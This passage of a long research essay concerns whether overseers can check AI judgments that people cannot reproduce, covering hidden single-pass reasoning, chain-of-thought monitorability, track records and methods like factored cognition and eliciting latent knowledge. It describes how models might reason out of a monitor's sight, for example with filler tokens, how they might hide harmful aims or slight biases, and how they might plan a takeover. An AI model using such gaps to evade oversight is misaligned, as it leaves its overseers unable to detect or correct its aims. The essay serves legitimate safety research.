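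Chess falls somewhere between memory and calculation. Astra scores 78%, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5, but specialised chess networks with far fewer weights also solve most puzzles in one pass, partly by looking a few moves ahead within that pass. Astra may do so much better at chess than at sudoku because chess positions contain familiar patterns that suggest good moves, while the given digits in a sudoku grid offer few such hints. Crosswords don't fit this explanation, because Astra scores only 24% on them even though they draw on vocabulary.

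The researchers also put the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to some limit, after a question and again asked for an immediate answer. With 500 of these filler numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points, from 77% to about 89%. On GPQA Diamond it rose by less than four points. The numbers contain no information about the problem and hardly change the depth of the pass, but they give the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel. An overseer reading the filler would see only counting. The gains suggest that on some problems Astra was limited partly by how much it could calculate in parallel, rather than by depth.

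### What a time horizon cannot express

A time horizon helps measure how much ordinary thinking a model can do without writing it down, but it is much less useful for detecting judgments that people cannot make.

The formula needs a human time t for every question. Ophthalmologists with no time limit could not tell men's eyes from women's in retinal photographs before they were trained on the task, so for them it has no t. Counting the time as infinite would give a 2017 network an unlimited horizon because of this one task, but leaving the task out would remove the ability that matters here. Ward and colleagues' other measure has a similar gap. It rates each question by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it, and they dropped any question that o3-mini never solved.

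The measure also depends on which people are timed. A professional chick sexer needs half a second, so a network that matched the professional would be credited with half a second of thought, regardless of the professional's years of practice. A model may also need no calculation to produce an obscure fact that takes a person an hour to work out, if it has memorized the answer. This seems to have happened on GPQA. Astra's success hardly depends on how long the questions take people, so the fitted curve is nearly flat and its halfway point lies far beyond the longest question in the suite.

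A horizon measures how much slower people are than the machine, which is the first of the three grades of irreproducibility. It can't measure the second or third, where more time doesn't help. A judgment like "Approach B looks more promising" may have no place on the scale, because nobody knows how long a person would need to make it correctly, or whether anyone could.

### Later tests and the role of pretraining

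The UK government's AI Security Institute has also found that models can now do more without written reasoning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

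According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without written working. Earlier models that the institute tested had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty and cover only mathematics, but they are consistent with the September results.

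Part of the explanation seems to lie in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity (fewer errors in predicting text) after pretraining reason better without written steps, and that some architecture changes also help. They call this ability an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

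The link makes sense because a model must predict each token in one pass during pretraining. Writers often leave out their working. A textbook may give the result of a calculation without the steps, and a scientific paper may report the method that worked but not the months of failed attempts before it. A model that predicts such text well must either remember the missing part or work it out internally. Lower perplexity may therefore reflect more stored knowledge, better calculation within the pass, or both.

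### What is known about Astra's architecture

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Such a network sends its internal state through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. Running the whole pass three times triples the opaque serial depth. But a looped network isn't necessarily deeper than a standard one. Sheffield and colleagues point out that 60 layers used twice have about the same depth as 120 layers used once.

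The report alarmed some safety experts (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. These worries prompted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to say that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

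Pachocki's statement rules out the most worrying designs, such as a model that passes its internal state along for thousands of steps. It leaves Astra's depth uncertain, because GPT-4's depth is not public either. Sheffield and colleagues note that the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and Astra may have been as shallow as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessor, a large increase given that depth normally takes three or four years to double.

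Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the looped design as a rumour. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he doesn't think looping explains why Astra writes less. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less often, so it needs to write less. He mentions two earlier OpenAI models that performed similarly, though one used 80% more tokens than the other, and nobody called the briefer model less interpretable. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the cause.

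His explanation accounts for shorter reasoning in normal use, but not for the September tests, where Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.5 even though it could write no reasoning at all. Greater depth could explain some of that improvement, and Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with this. Better pretraining could also have helped, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

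Redwood Research wants developers to report the opaque serial depth of their models. This would reveal a switch to reasoning without text, but it would miss improvements from pretraining alone, which can make a new model's single-pass judgments better without changing its depth.

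## What the cases share, and what one uncheckable step does to a chain

Better pretraining may keep improving single-pass judgments, but how they compare with people's judgments depends heavily on the task. The table compares one pass, or a few run in parallel, with the best people tested. Grade 1 means people cannot match the judgment at the same speed, grade 2 means they cannot match it with unlimited time, and grade 3 means they cannot match it even after training.

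| Judgment | One pass compared with people | Grade shown | When the right answer comes out | Did people learn it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A move in Go | About 1,100 rating points below the best player | 1, probably | End of the game | Professionals study the programs, with unclear effect on their judgment |
| A move in chess | Grandmaster level in blitz | 1 | End of the game | Partly: 13 of 52 puzzles before study, 24 after |
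| Sex from a retina | 97% of pairs, against 52% | 2 | At once | Partly: 66% after 15 minutes |
| Race from an X-ray | AUC of at least 0.97, people not measured | None | At once | Nobody tried |
| Place from a street scene | Won all six games against a top professional | 1 | At once | Not tested |
| Next token of a text | 56%, against 29% | 1 | At once | Not in five hours of practice |
| A man's or a woman's blog post | 80%, against 60% | 1 | At once | Not tested |
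| Science questions (GPT-6 Astra) | 89%, no fair comparison | 1 | At once | Specialists already knew the answers |
| The real finding of a neuroscience study | 81%, against 63% | 1 | After the experiment | Not tested |
| The better of two AI research ideas | 64%, against 49% | 1, weakly | After trying both | Not tested |

Several of the widest gaps are in tasks that nobody had a reason to practise. Doctors never needed to tell a patient's sex from a retina, and no job requires guessing tokens. In chess and Go, which people have studied for centuries with a clear result after every game, the best players can still beat a network limited to a single pass if they have time to think. Guessing places from street scenes is an exception, because it has professional players and the network beat one of the best. Practice might narrow some of the other gaps, though the short course on retinas closed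 only a third of that one.

Only the retina study makes a good case for grade 2, and no study establishes grade 3. But the table is biased, because researchers can show that a network judges better than people only where they have the right answers to score both against. A judgment that nobody can check could not appear in it. The evidence for superhuman judgment therefore comes almost entirely from questions where an overseer needs that evidence least, and it does not extend to judging a three-year research plan.

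### The closest case to approach B

The case in the bottom row comes closest to the plan. Models not trained for the task had done no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas, so for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past pairs, telling it only which idea had won. Before each choice, a program wrote search queries, fetched earlier papers and summarised the relevant ones. The model then named a winner without giving reasons, so an overseer would have seen pages of readable notes but no explanation of the choice.

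The trained model was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, but only 48% when the researchers instead trained it to write out its reasoning before the verdict. This drop does not prove that the judgment is hard to put into words, because the examples of reasoning came from the untrained model, and the researchers suspect that most of them were unsound even when they ended in the right answer.

The most relevant comparison is a small one, in which five specialists each spent about nine minutes on each of 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the model was right on 29. Picking the best specialist for each topic after the fact raises the human score to 27, two fewer than the model.

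### Three reasons to read a chain

People read a model's reasoning for different purposes, and a line that they cannot reproduce affects each of them differently:

1. Confirming: they want to know whether the answer is right.
2. Noticing a bad aim: they want to know whether the model is working towards something harmful.
3. Learning: they want to come away able to do some of this themselves.

Take confirming first. Suppose the research plan has 20 lines, all of which must hold for the plan to work. The overseer checks 19 of them and is 99% sure of each, but can be only 60% sure that B is the better approach. If the errors are independent, the whole plan holds with a probability of

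0.99¹⁹ × 0.60 ≈ 0.50

If the overseer could be 99% sure of each of the 20 lines, the figure would be 82%. More careful work on the costs, the staffing and the summaries of earlier research could raise the 50% to at most 60%. When a conclusion depends on a step the overseer can't check, she can't be more confident in the conclusion than she is in that step. Here, three years of work depend on such a step.

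The ceiling exists because nobody can check the line. If people can check a step, whether they could have thought of it doesn't affect its correctness.

### A step that nobody foresaw and anyone can check

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, one can undo the map near that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one completely.

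On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map in three variables that disproves the conjecture. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, prints it in full. With x, y and z as the three inputs, the outputs are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
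- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A brief calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. It then remains to find two inputs with the same output, since no map can be undone if it sends two points to one place. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), the term 1 + xy is −1/2, and the three outputs are:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

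The two outputs are the same, which settles an 87-year-old question with school arithmetic. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives this output. The journalist Eva Roytburg reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) that someone had checked the result in the proof checker Lean by the time the London mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently confirmed it with another proof checker, Isabelle.

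The map was hard to find. For polynomials of this size, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which must be zero. The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such an example.

Little is known about how Fable reached the result. Tao's post credits the model but doesn't describe its method. A footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) adds that the prompt included encouragement, similar to the "keep going" messages that staff sent Claude during its work on another problem. The decisive idea may have come in a single pass or from hours of written calculation, so the case isn't evidence of what a model can do in one pass. It does show that people can be certain of a result without knowing how it was found.

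### What a track record can establish

An overseer can't check a judgment like "Approach B looks more promising" directly, as one can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, but can still ask how often such judgments have been right. Hatcheries trusted chick sexers because of their track records, without knowing what the sexers saw, since cockerels' combs revealed every mistake within about a month. A good enough record can show that a system is reliable on average for questions like those in the record, and how much more often it is right when it is confident.

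The difficulty is the number of cases this takes. Suppose that a model picks the better approach 80% of the time and a panel of experts 75% of the time. To tell two such rates apart, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if the rates were really equal, the test would wrongly report a difference only one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that a real difference of this size would show up four times in five. With rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the formula gives

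n ≈ 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The number grows quickly as the rates get closer, because the difference between them is squared:

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,090 |
| 80% and 79% | About 25,600 |

By the same formula, detecting a gap like the one between 29 and 22 correct out of 45 would take about 155 pairs in each group. The model and the specialists judged the same pairs, which may reduce the number needed somewhat, but 45 is still too few to be confident that the model is better.

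An average is also weak evidence about rare failures. A model that makes a ruinous choice once in every 1,000 decisions would have about a 34% chance (0.999¹⁰⁹⁰) of making none in 1,090 trials. If a model has no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that ruinous choices happen less than once in 10,000 decisions, the laboratory would need about 30,000 trials without one.

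Even that calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones. KataGo's results in ordinary games did not reveal the positions in which an amateur could beat it, and an attacker who knew of such positions could produce them at will. A research model could fail in a similar way without any attacker if a laboratory that had used it successfully in one field started asking it about another.

### Outcomes that come too late

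Short AI experiments can supply a record. If each took 66 hours on one chip, 100 chips could run 1,090 of them in about a month. A funder running ten three-year programmes at a time would need 327 years to complete the same number.

The model would be replaced long before that, since laboratories now release new models within months of one another. The record describes the old network, and a successor with different weights may do better on average but still fail in new places. The overseer would have to judge how much of the old record carries over, with no track record for that judgment.

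Some outcomes are too dangerous to collect, even if they would come quickly. Nobody can let a model make a thousand decisions about the safety of a hazardous experiment just to see how many end in disaster. A laboratory that tries only option B also never learns whether option A would have worked sooner or better.

A laboratory can sometimes replace the slow outcome with a faster one. It could ask the model what the early results of each approach should look like, spend two months on each, and then commit the rest of the budget. This makes part of the line checkable, but it works only if results from the first two months are a guide to the following 34. An approach that starts slowly and succeeds late would always lose this comparison.

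### Can one line hide a bad aim?

An overseer who can't tell whether B is the better approach may still be able to tell that the model intends harm. According to Emmons and colleagues, this requires that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning to succeed, the incriminating part of the reasoning appears in the chain in readable form. In their example, the model proposes lying to a user to gain full control of the user's computer, and an overseer doesn't need superhuman judgment to object to that.

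The forward pass is shallow, which is a reason to expect such lines. In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Roger gives an example of a thought he considers too long for one pass. The model would have to work out that it is probably in training, that its long-term goals will survive only if it scores well, what behaviour would score well, and therefore which token to write next. He also doubts that training could give the model a ready-made substitute for such planning, because a model earns no reward for carrying out the first 1% of a takeover.

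On this argument, the line about approach B can be far beyond the overseer's understanding and still be safe in one important respect. If choosing B were the first step of a harmful plan, the model would also have to choose the later steps and adapt them to the laboratory's responses, and some of that reasoning would have to be written down. Astra's longer time horizon without written reasoning means that more reasoning can now go unseen than Roger expected in 2023, but the equivalent of 15 to 40 minutes of human thought is still very little for a plan that takes years to carry out.

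Catching written plans can also help developers make later ones rarer, and this benefit accumulates. Roger imagined a system that produces one deceptive plan an hour for ten years, with overseers who miss one in a million. The chance that at least one plan gets through is about 8%. If each plan they catch helps developers make the next one 1% rarer, the chance falls to 0.06%.

But a harmful influence need not be a plan. Training might leave a model with a slight tilt towards approaches that use a lot of computing power, perhaps because they tended to give quick, measurable gains in its training examples. When A and B are close, the tilt determines which one the model picks, and the model has no further reasoning to write down. If it picks the computing-heavy option in 60% of close decisions instead of 50%, it will pick that option about 20 more times in 200 decisions. The overseers do not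 catch any of these changed decisions, so they cannot learn from them.

Roger recognised a mild version of this, warning in a footnote that a model might be heavily biased towards agreeing with its user without ever thinking explicitly about how to do so. He saw this as a reason not to ask such a system certain questions, but thought people could still make great progress with it.

How much the reply matters depends on what the tilt is. A planner can respond when overseers change the rules, but a fixed tilt keeps pushing the same way and loses its effect once someone finds and corrects for it. A fixed tilt would do the most damage where single choices have large consequences, or where the model is so much better than people at something like hacking that, as Roger conceded, crude heuristics would be enough.

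Overseers can also check a model's choices for bias without understanding them, by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas being compared and counted the model's answer as wrong if it changed. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing ideas, which had little effect on the trained model. The model did slightly favour ideas with longer descriptions. The researchers then had a language model propose hundreds more such tests.

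These tests can rule out only the biases that a person or another model looks for. Counting decisions is slower, because it takes about 194 close choices to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split, by a variant of the formula above. It also requires someone to know in advance that an unbiased judge would have split those choices evenly, and nobody knows this about choices that no person can evaluate.

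### Learning from an answer

A reader who hopes to learn from the chain will learn nothing from the line about approach B. They may learn from the surrounding lines what each approach requires and who has tried it, but they will be no better at choosing between the next two approaches.

Fable's map left mathematicians in much the same position at first, although they could be certain it was right. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Buzzard described understanding as being able to regenerate a result from its central idea. By that standard, a proof checker's approval does not help anyone understand the result.

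According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation one day later, which he had also found with AI. In Tao's version, the map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any one of them can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied to form the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output. The rest of the construction reduces the problem to three variables and keeps this property. Tao still found one step miraculous and had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

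People could then build on the idea. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives new examples in four and five variables and a construction that covers every higher number of variables. Fable also helped with those proofs.

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, asked in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how a person could have found the map without AI. A former student, Stefan Maubach, had pointed out that the map's third polynomial factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which cannot happen in a map with a polynomial inverse. Van den Essen therefore began with the simplest factorable polynomial he could think of, x + x²y + x³z. He assumed that the other two polynomials contained z only to the first power and made the simplest choice at every later step. This left a handful of unknown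 numbers to solve for, and the solution was Alpöge's map with its variables rescaled.

The mathematics is elementary, and in principle someone could have done it decades ago. But van den Essen had the finished map, so he knew that a solution existed in three variables and which polynomial to start from. Laboratory researchers who read "approach B looks more promising" get a similar hint about where to look, but they have no way to calculate beforehand whether it is any good.

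## Whether people can be given what the model has learned

Van den Essen could rebuild Fable's map with simple algebra because he had the finished map. Safety researchers would like to do this more generally, by rebuilding a model's judgments out of steps that people can follow or by teaching people what the model learned in training. One proposal is factored cognition, in which people keep dividing a hard problem into smaller ones until each piece is easy enough for one person to handle in a short time.

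Two well-known designs are HCH and debate. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of assistants, who have assistants of their own, and so on down. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can judge the last disputed statement. Rafael Harth points out in *Intuition* that each design still contains an undivided step that a person must do in their head, either combining the assistants' answers or judging the final statement.

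### Ramanujan's flashes

Harth quotes an objection that the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described on the AI Alignment Podcast. Its example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. As Shah tells it, when someone asked Ramanujan how he had solved a very hard problem, he would reply that he had asked himself what the answer should be and had seen that it should be a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on). Then he had asked himself which one, and had the answer. Hardly anyone else could have carried out either of these two steps. Shah called such "magic flashes of intuition" the hard cases for factored cognition.

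Ramanujan's flashes of insight were very reliable. His notebooks state about 3,000 to 4,000 theorems and rarely hint at a proof, according to *Bruce C Berndt*, a University of Illinois profile of the mathematician who edited them. In 1977 Berndt set out to prove every claim in them that nobody had yet proved. *Percentage of Ramanujan's conjectures that were proven correct* (2018) cites an interview with him that puts the share of correct results above 99.7%, which leaves a dozen or so mistakes at most.

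Some of Ramanujan's best-known errors concern prime numbers. He sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy formulas for how many primes lie below a given number, and thought they were far more accurate than they are. Hardy later blamed Ramanujan's ignorance of complex analysis, which the correct theory depends on. Someone who trusted these formulas because of Ramanujan's overall record would have been misled.

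Mathematicians could divide the work of checking Ramanujan's results because a proof is a chain of small steps. The checking took decades and did not teach them to have his sudden insights. Where proofs exist, his case is therefore less discouraging for factored cognition than Shah's account suggests. But there is no proof to settle a choice between two research approaches.

### Primitives that cost years

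Harth thinks that people misunderstand intuition and use the word only when they cannot explain a result afterwards, however they reached it. Someone who catches a ball has no access to the calculation that predicted where it would land. Someone who sees 8 × 5 thinks "40" without noticing any working. A mathematician may feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later, but that proof cannot be the reason for the earlier feeling. People do not usually call any of these intuition.

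On this view, all thinking rests on hidden steps. Harth calls them primitives, a borrowed term for anything a person's brain can compute without the person seeing how. A chess player has primitives that rate positions, and Ramanujan had one that suggested solutions to certain problems. Dividing a task can at best reduce it to the primitives of the people doing the work.

If those people lack a primitive that the task needs, they must manage without it or acquire it. Harth thinks that acquiring one usually takes talent and long experience. He mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours for mastering a field, though he doubts it is literally true. At eight hours a day, that is 1,250 working days, which is far too long for a design in which each person works briefly and passes on a result. The designers could start with experts, but could not teach them much more.

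Harth may be too pessimistic. Short lessons helped people tell the sex of chicks, read retinal images and, apparently, find some of AlphaZero's moves, though nobody learned any of these skills fully that way.

### An argument about many small workers

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification, a plan for training AI that uses factored cognition. A network first learns to imitate a person who works for a short time. Many copies of it then work together on harder questions, a new network learns to imitate the group, and the cycle repeats.

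In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, set out his doubts about this plan, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky pictured people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, with no one seeing the whole. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. He argued that if the system understands something that no worker in it does, the workers' good intentions do not carry over to the system, because they cannot tell what it is using that understanding for.

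Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without writing them all out. If each worker starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, an everyday comparison such as acceleration may give them some idea of a second derivative. But he knew of no comparison that would explain the whole method well enough for them to use it in a design. He did not see how these workers could invent the method unless they were running, without understanding it, a program that was itself an intelligent machine.

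Christiano answered that he had never claimed that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. In his view, systems become dangerous when something in them is optimising for the wrong goal. He wanted to start with weak agents that do not optimise for the wrong goal, combine them in ways that do not introduce such optimisation, and repeat. He thought the two of them disagreed about whether thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle this by experiment, on simple tasks where their expectations differed. Elsewhere he argued that people can distribute anything they can write down formally, and that intuition then only helps them reach faster the conclusions that the formal rules would also reach.

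Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from AlphaGo. Christiano used it as a model for amplification, since search improves on the network's moves and the network then learns from the search. Yudkowsky replied that Go has an exact test of success, which is which player wins. He argued that without such a test, a system that learns from longer runs of itself can improve only as far as its own judgment would take it.

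Christiano accepted one limit, which he credited to the researcher Wei Dai. A person may have learned a skill that exists only in the connections of their brain and works only on the kind of input they learned it from. Other people cannot recover the skill by dividing up the task, and have to learn it again from the data. Christiano did not regard this as fatal to his method, since he had never expected it to produce knowledge of the world without contact with the world. He wanted to know whether the group, once it had the data, could learn as well as anything else could.

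This limit matters for the line "approach B looks more promising". If that judgment rests on a million faint cues, a million workers could easily check one each and add up their results, but they wouldn't know how much each cue should count, because the model learned those weights in training.

### Searching for a text that helps people predict

In 2020 Christiano proposed a way to get such knowledge out of the data in a form that people can use. He called it learning the prior. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. It starts with a set of questions whose answers are known and a second set whose answers are not. In the laboratory's case, the first set might be thousands of past choices between research approaches, along with how they turned out. The method works like this:

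1. A program proposes a text, Z, that might help people to answer the questions, such as a handbook on judging research.
2. People say how likely they think it is that Z is true. This is Prior(Z).
3. People who take Z for granted look at single questions, x, and say how probable the known answer, y, is. This is f(y | x, Z).
4. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of human judgment, so that the program can try far more texts than people could read.
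5. The program searches for the Z with the highest score.
6. People use that Z to answer a random sample of the new questions. A network learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

The score is

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all the questions with known answers. Suppose there are 100 of them and two texts to choose from. The average in the table is a geometric mean, the number that gives the right product when multiplied by itself 100 times.

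| | Sensible text | Strange text |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average probability that readers give the right answer | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Log of the prior | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Sum over 100 answers | −51.1 | −22.3 |
| Score | −51.8 | −24.6 |

The method chooses the strange text by a wide margin, although people think it five times less likely to be true. It would have chosen the sensible text if there had been five or fewer known answers, but with 100, it would do so only if people gave the strange text a prior below about two in ten trillion. The method can therefore lead people to adopt ideas they would never have believed on first reading, if those ideas help them predict.

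The prior matters most when two texts predict equally well. In Barnes's example, the labelled photographs show huskies only on snow. One text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other gives the rule that a picture shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. Both predict the labels correctly, but an ordinary network might well learn the second rule and fail on a husky on grass. People find the first text far more plausible, so it gets the higher score.

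If this worked for research plans, it would directly answer the challenge to oversight, because an overseer with the right handbook could compare approaches A and B and reach the model's judgment herself.

### How much would the text have to contain?

Barnes describes several obstacles. Searching through long texts is hard, because a program cannot improve a text by the small numerical adjustments that train a network. Words may also be a poor way to convey what a network has learned. Showing someone a few huskies works better than describing one. Barnes also doubts that anyone knows how to write instructions that would let a person predict how proteins fold. She compares the problem to that of a blind person labeling photographs with only written instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges and shapes by arithmetic on individual pixels.

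Christiano suggested making Z much larger, perhaps a whole library, and having AI systems find the relevant passages or debate what they imply. Without something like this, the predictions could be no better than those of a person who has read a few pages, and someone who has practised for years might predict better.

Another option is to let Z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this unit responds to dogs' ears". People could then use the network's ability to detect ears without understanding how it does so, and judge only how the parts fit together. But somebody would have to check that the notes were true. If someone wrote that the snow detector was a husky detector, checking the note against the labelled photographs would not reveal the mistake. A person might notice it by seeing that neither ears nor fur affected the supposed husky detector.

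About a year after his proposal, Christiano had moved away from the idea of Z as a huge text that another model summarises. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes him as saying that Z would have to reflect something more like the structure of the original network. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, thought Z would probably end up being the network's weights. Barnes said in an interview that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, though she still thought the direction was right.

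If Z has to be the weights, people have gained little. The chess network that earned a grandmaster's rating in blitz has 270 million weights. Someone reading nonstop at one weight per second would need more than eight years to finish, and would not play any better afterwards. People would still have to interpret the network, which was the overseers' original problem.

### When training is cheaper than science

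Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why the gap between people and models might persist even if AI systems helped people to learn. In their example, an AI that guards a diamond predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and picks actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake while the camera still showed what looks like a diamond.

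The AI can predict the picture, so it has presumably learned what happens to the diamond. The researchers would like to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond honestly, but they can train it only on cases where people know the answer. On those cases, a reporter that translates what the AI has learned would do as well as one that gives the answer a person would give after watching the video. The two reporters differ only when people are wrong, and the training contains no such cases.

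Christiano and colleagues look for a plausible way each possible remedy could fail. One remedy is to have AI assistants help people do more science, so that they can label harder cases correctly. This could fail because gradient descent, which trains a network through small adjustments, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with less computing power than science needs. Gradient descent makes any change that improves the network's predictions, whereas people, even with help, change their beliefs only in ways they understand.

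They illustrate this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They find it very plausible that training a more powerful successor would cost much less than training a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. Biology might then advance mainly through networks that predict well but that nobody understands. A reader of Harth's *Intuition* makes a similar point about calculators, which can do arithmetic but would need a lot of extra machinery to explain how they reached each answer.

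This argument is about what could happen and isn't based on measurements. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that work however capable AI becomes. They also require that a solution cost only slightly more than training the AI without it. The objection would be weaker if a laboratory were willing to pay ten times as much for a model that people can learn from, but its competitors might go ahead without doing the same.

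### Concepts that do not match

Another proposed remedy, learning the prior, searches directly for the beliefs that predict best. Even if the search succeeded, the best model of the world might not contain the concepts that people care about, such as "diamond".

Some mismatches are easy to deal with. If the AI records what is at every point in space, a program can find the diamond by checking each point. It is harder when the AI's concepts leave out the things people ask about. For example, an AI might forecast politics from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases, in which a network's way of thinking has no short description.

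In the case of the research plan, the laboratory's staff could learn to predict that approach B will succeed but still be unable to tell whether it is dangerous, because the handbook might sort approaches into types unrelated to the risk to patients or the chance of a leak.

Christiano and colleagues are somewhat hopeful, because understanding a finished model may be much easier than discovering it. They imagine that we live in a simulation and aliens hand us its code. Discovering the simulation's rules through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code and its output side by side, people might match the code to familiar things in a few years.

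They also require less than full understanding. The diamond's owner needs to be told honestly whether it is still in the vault, but doesn't need to know how the thief got in. The training method that labelled blog posts without human answers has a similar aim, though it works only where the model already has the right concept. The overseer would learn from an honest answer whether the model really expects B to succeed, but not whether that expectation is reliable.

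### Putting internal states into words

The natural language autoencoder is the most direct recent attempt to read what a network has computed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built these autoencoders for several of Anthropic's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Fabien Roger, whose hypotheses began this discussion, helped draft a proposal for a similar design in 2023.

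Christiano's method judges a text by how well people predict with it. An autoencoder judges a text by how well another network can use it to rebuild an internal state:

1. A program copies the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. Call this list h.
2. A modified copy of the model takes in h and writes a description of it, in fewer than 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, cut off after the same layer, reads only the description and produces a new list, ĥ.
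4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the lists. Always guessing this average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The Claude autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal does not require readable English. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into garbled text that the second copy could still decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, and penalised the first copy for drifting too far from that style. When they later paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly, so the descriptions do not seem to contain much hidden code.

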